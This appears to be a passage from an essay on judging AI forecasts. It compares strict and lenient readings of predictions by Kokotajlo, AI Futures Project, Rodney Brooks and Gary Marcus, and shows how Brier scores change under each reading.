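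Kokotajlo already had a good reputation as a forecaster because of his 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the new scenario, said of the earlier one, "He got it all right," but immediately took this back and listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

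A strict judge would count all three as misses. A lenient judge might accept the first two, because the events did happen, and early. The third also depends on the reading, since "a rise in propaganda" could refer to how much of it people produce or how many people it persuades.

In early 2026 the scenario's writers graded their own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that, on the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. That figure measures speed, not the share of forecasts that were correct. At that speed, something they expected after 12 months would take about 18.5 months (12/0.65). If every forecast were late by that proportion, a strict judge would mark them all as missed, although the writers would have been right about the direction and roughly right about the speed.

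Both results are useful. Someone who had planned for a particular month would care about the misses, and someone comparing the scenario with a forecast of no progress would care more about the 65%.

The total also depends on items that nobody can look up, such as uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. AI Futures Project replied that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it published before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, released a study that found AI tools slowing programmers down. By the end of 2025, it thought uplift had reached roughly the level it had once assumed for the start of the year. One reader noted how uncertain the evidence was, since people using the same model had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

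This item scored only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mainly because the graders had changed their minds about the level of uplift, and much less because of how fast it was growing. They had compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their old one for April 2025.

The choice of starting point can change the score a lot. Suppose the forecast was that uplift would rise from 20% to 50%, and the graders now believe that it started at 10% and has reached 25%. Measured from the old starting point, it has risen 5 of the predicted 30 points, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen 15, or 50%. Under the first calculation, the forecasters lose credit for misjudging the starting point as well as the later change. This is stricter, but fair if the starting point was part of their forecast.

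The grader added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and had moved further ahead since the grading. A judge who quotes the 65% should therefore give its date.

### Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, has kept one of the most open records among sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He has reviewed the forecasts every January since and promised to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had "held up pretty well" and that overall he had been slightly too optimistic.

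In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something he had expected to take much longer appears to have happened, but where he thinks companies delivered less than they had promised. The main case is his forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He says Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, now runs a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early.

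Brooks argues that Waymo's service doesn't count because people at the company can direct the cars remotely when they get stuck. He has good evidence that the cars rely on this help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars blocked junctions. The company explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a person at a dark signal, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. Brooks says that in 2018 people understood self-driving cars to need no such help.

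The case against him is that no driver sits in the car, which is what most passengers mean by "driverless", and that his forecast didn't mention remote staff. His better defense is that he wrote of "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations and compared the service to Uber and ordinary taxis. Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely leaves him at his door.

By mid-2026 Brooks had relaxed his definition for a different forecast, that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) allows services with remote operators to count. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so the forecast looks safe on either reading.

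Brooks also takes credit for predicting that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, which he identifies as large language models. But his forecast said it would be "beyond deep learning". Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and Brooks explains that language models are built on such networks.

| Brooks's forecast | Strict reading | Lenient reading | The reading he uses |
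|---|---|---|---|
| No driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Right so far, because people help the cars remotely | Wrong by about eight years | Strict |
| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Right so far | Right so far | Lenient |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 | Right in 2023 | Lenient |

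Each reading is defensible on its own, but Brooks reads strictly in the one case where a lenient reading would make his forecast wrong, and leniently where a strict one would deny him credit. This is easy to see because he leaves the original wording in place, which few optimists have done. He also records misses, such as his forecast that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

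Brooks's total includes seven forecasts with dates from 2026 to 2028, which he marked as settled in mid-2026 because he saw no chance of the events happening in time. He is probably right, but a judge should wait for the dates. He also uses "no earlier than" forecasts, which fail only if the event happens before the stated date, so a forecaster could get an excellent record by listing many improbable inventions with distant dates. The taxi forecasts deserve more attention than the flying car forecasts because companies were promising such services within a few years.

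### Marcus on GPT-2

Some of Gary Marcus's early criticisms of language models weren't forecasts, so judging them takes a different kind of care. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quoted his claim that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, gave "highly unreliable" answers because it had no clear sense of what concepts mean. One of his examples stated that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, and left the model to complete the text. The reader showed that a newer model correctly concluded that Peter loves Susan, and asked whether denying that such models reason was moving the goalposts.

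On a strict reading, Marcus was only describing GPT-2, so he has nothing to concede. As with Dreyfus's remark about the chess programs of 1965, a later program's success doesn't make the description false. On a lenient reading, he was forecasting that models without some explicit representation of meaning would keep failing at such things, and he was wrong on these examples.

Marcus replied, as he did about the picture bet, that companies can train on well-known examples. One reader tested this by altering some of Marcus's 2022 image examples. ChatGPT correctly drew an altered arrangement of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy. But it made many errors on one of Marcus's newer prompts, which included a woman writing with her left hand and a watch showing 3:20.

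Marcus named a different sentence as his main claim from 2022, that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (made-up claims stated with confidence) or reasoning. This is a real forecast, but it is hard to score because "solve" has no defined threshold and nobody has tested data alone, since companies have also changed how they train models and what tools the models can use. A judge could reasonably call it unresolved. Marcus has since made claims that are easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

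### Forecasts with numbers

The same collection shows that a forecast is easier to score when it includes a numerical probability. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human within a year was marked mostly false, with a warning that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast difficult to evaluate. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the forecast contributes 0.36 to a Brier score.

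Brooks's forecast about electric cars is almost as easy to judge. He wrote that they would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in 2025, with a record of 10.5% in the third quarter, when buyers hurried to use a tax credit before it ended. The only ambiguity was whether "electric cars" included hybrids, and Brooks has since explained that he meant only battery cars.

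Benchmark scores work similarly. If someone predicts that the best model will score 60% on a named test by December and it scores 45%, the error is 15 points whether a friend or a critic is judging. The judge still has to check the test version, the deadline and the harness. The choice of harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points.

A precise forecast can leave a larger disagreement unresolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected machines to match humans at most work before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. But someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think such machines are far off because they consider benchmarks a weak proxy. Epoch gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. The two could make the same benchmark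 forecasts and earn the same scores while disagreeing by decades about when machines will match humans at most work.

### Reporting both scores

A judge who publishes only one score chooses a reading on the reader's behalf. It is better to give the strict score, the lenient score and the items that account for the difference. For the invented case, the whole report could look like this.

| | Strict | Lenient |
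|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimist's Brier score | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Pessimist's Brier score | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Items that differ | Holidays, song and timetables not met, because a person helped | All three met, because AI did most of the work |

The judge must score both forecasters under the same reading in each column. If the song counts as a hit for the optimist, it must count as a miss for the pessimist. Items that nobody can decide belong in a separate list, as in Armstrong's exercise, where they made up more than a tenth of the verdicts. Dropping them or counting them all as misses would change the total.

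Someone who needs a single score can weight each disputed item by how likely it is that the forecasters meant the lenient reading. If the judge thinks the strict and lenient readings are equally likely for each item, the expected number of milestones met is 4.5, and the optimist scores 0.37 and the pessimist 0.31. The pessimist is ahead at this weight, but the two tie if the judge gives the lenient reading a probability of two thirds, so the judge has to report the weight with the score.
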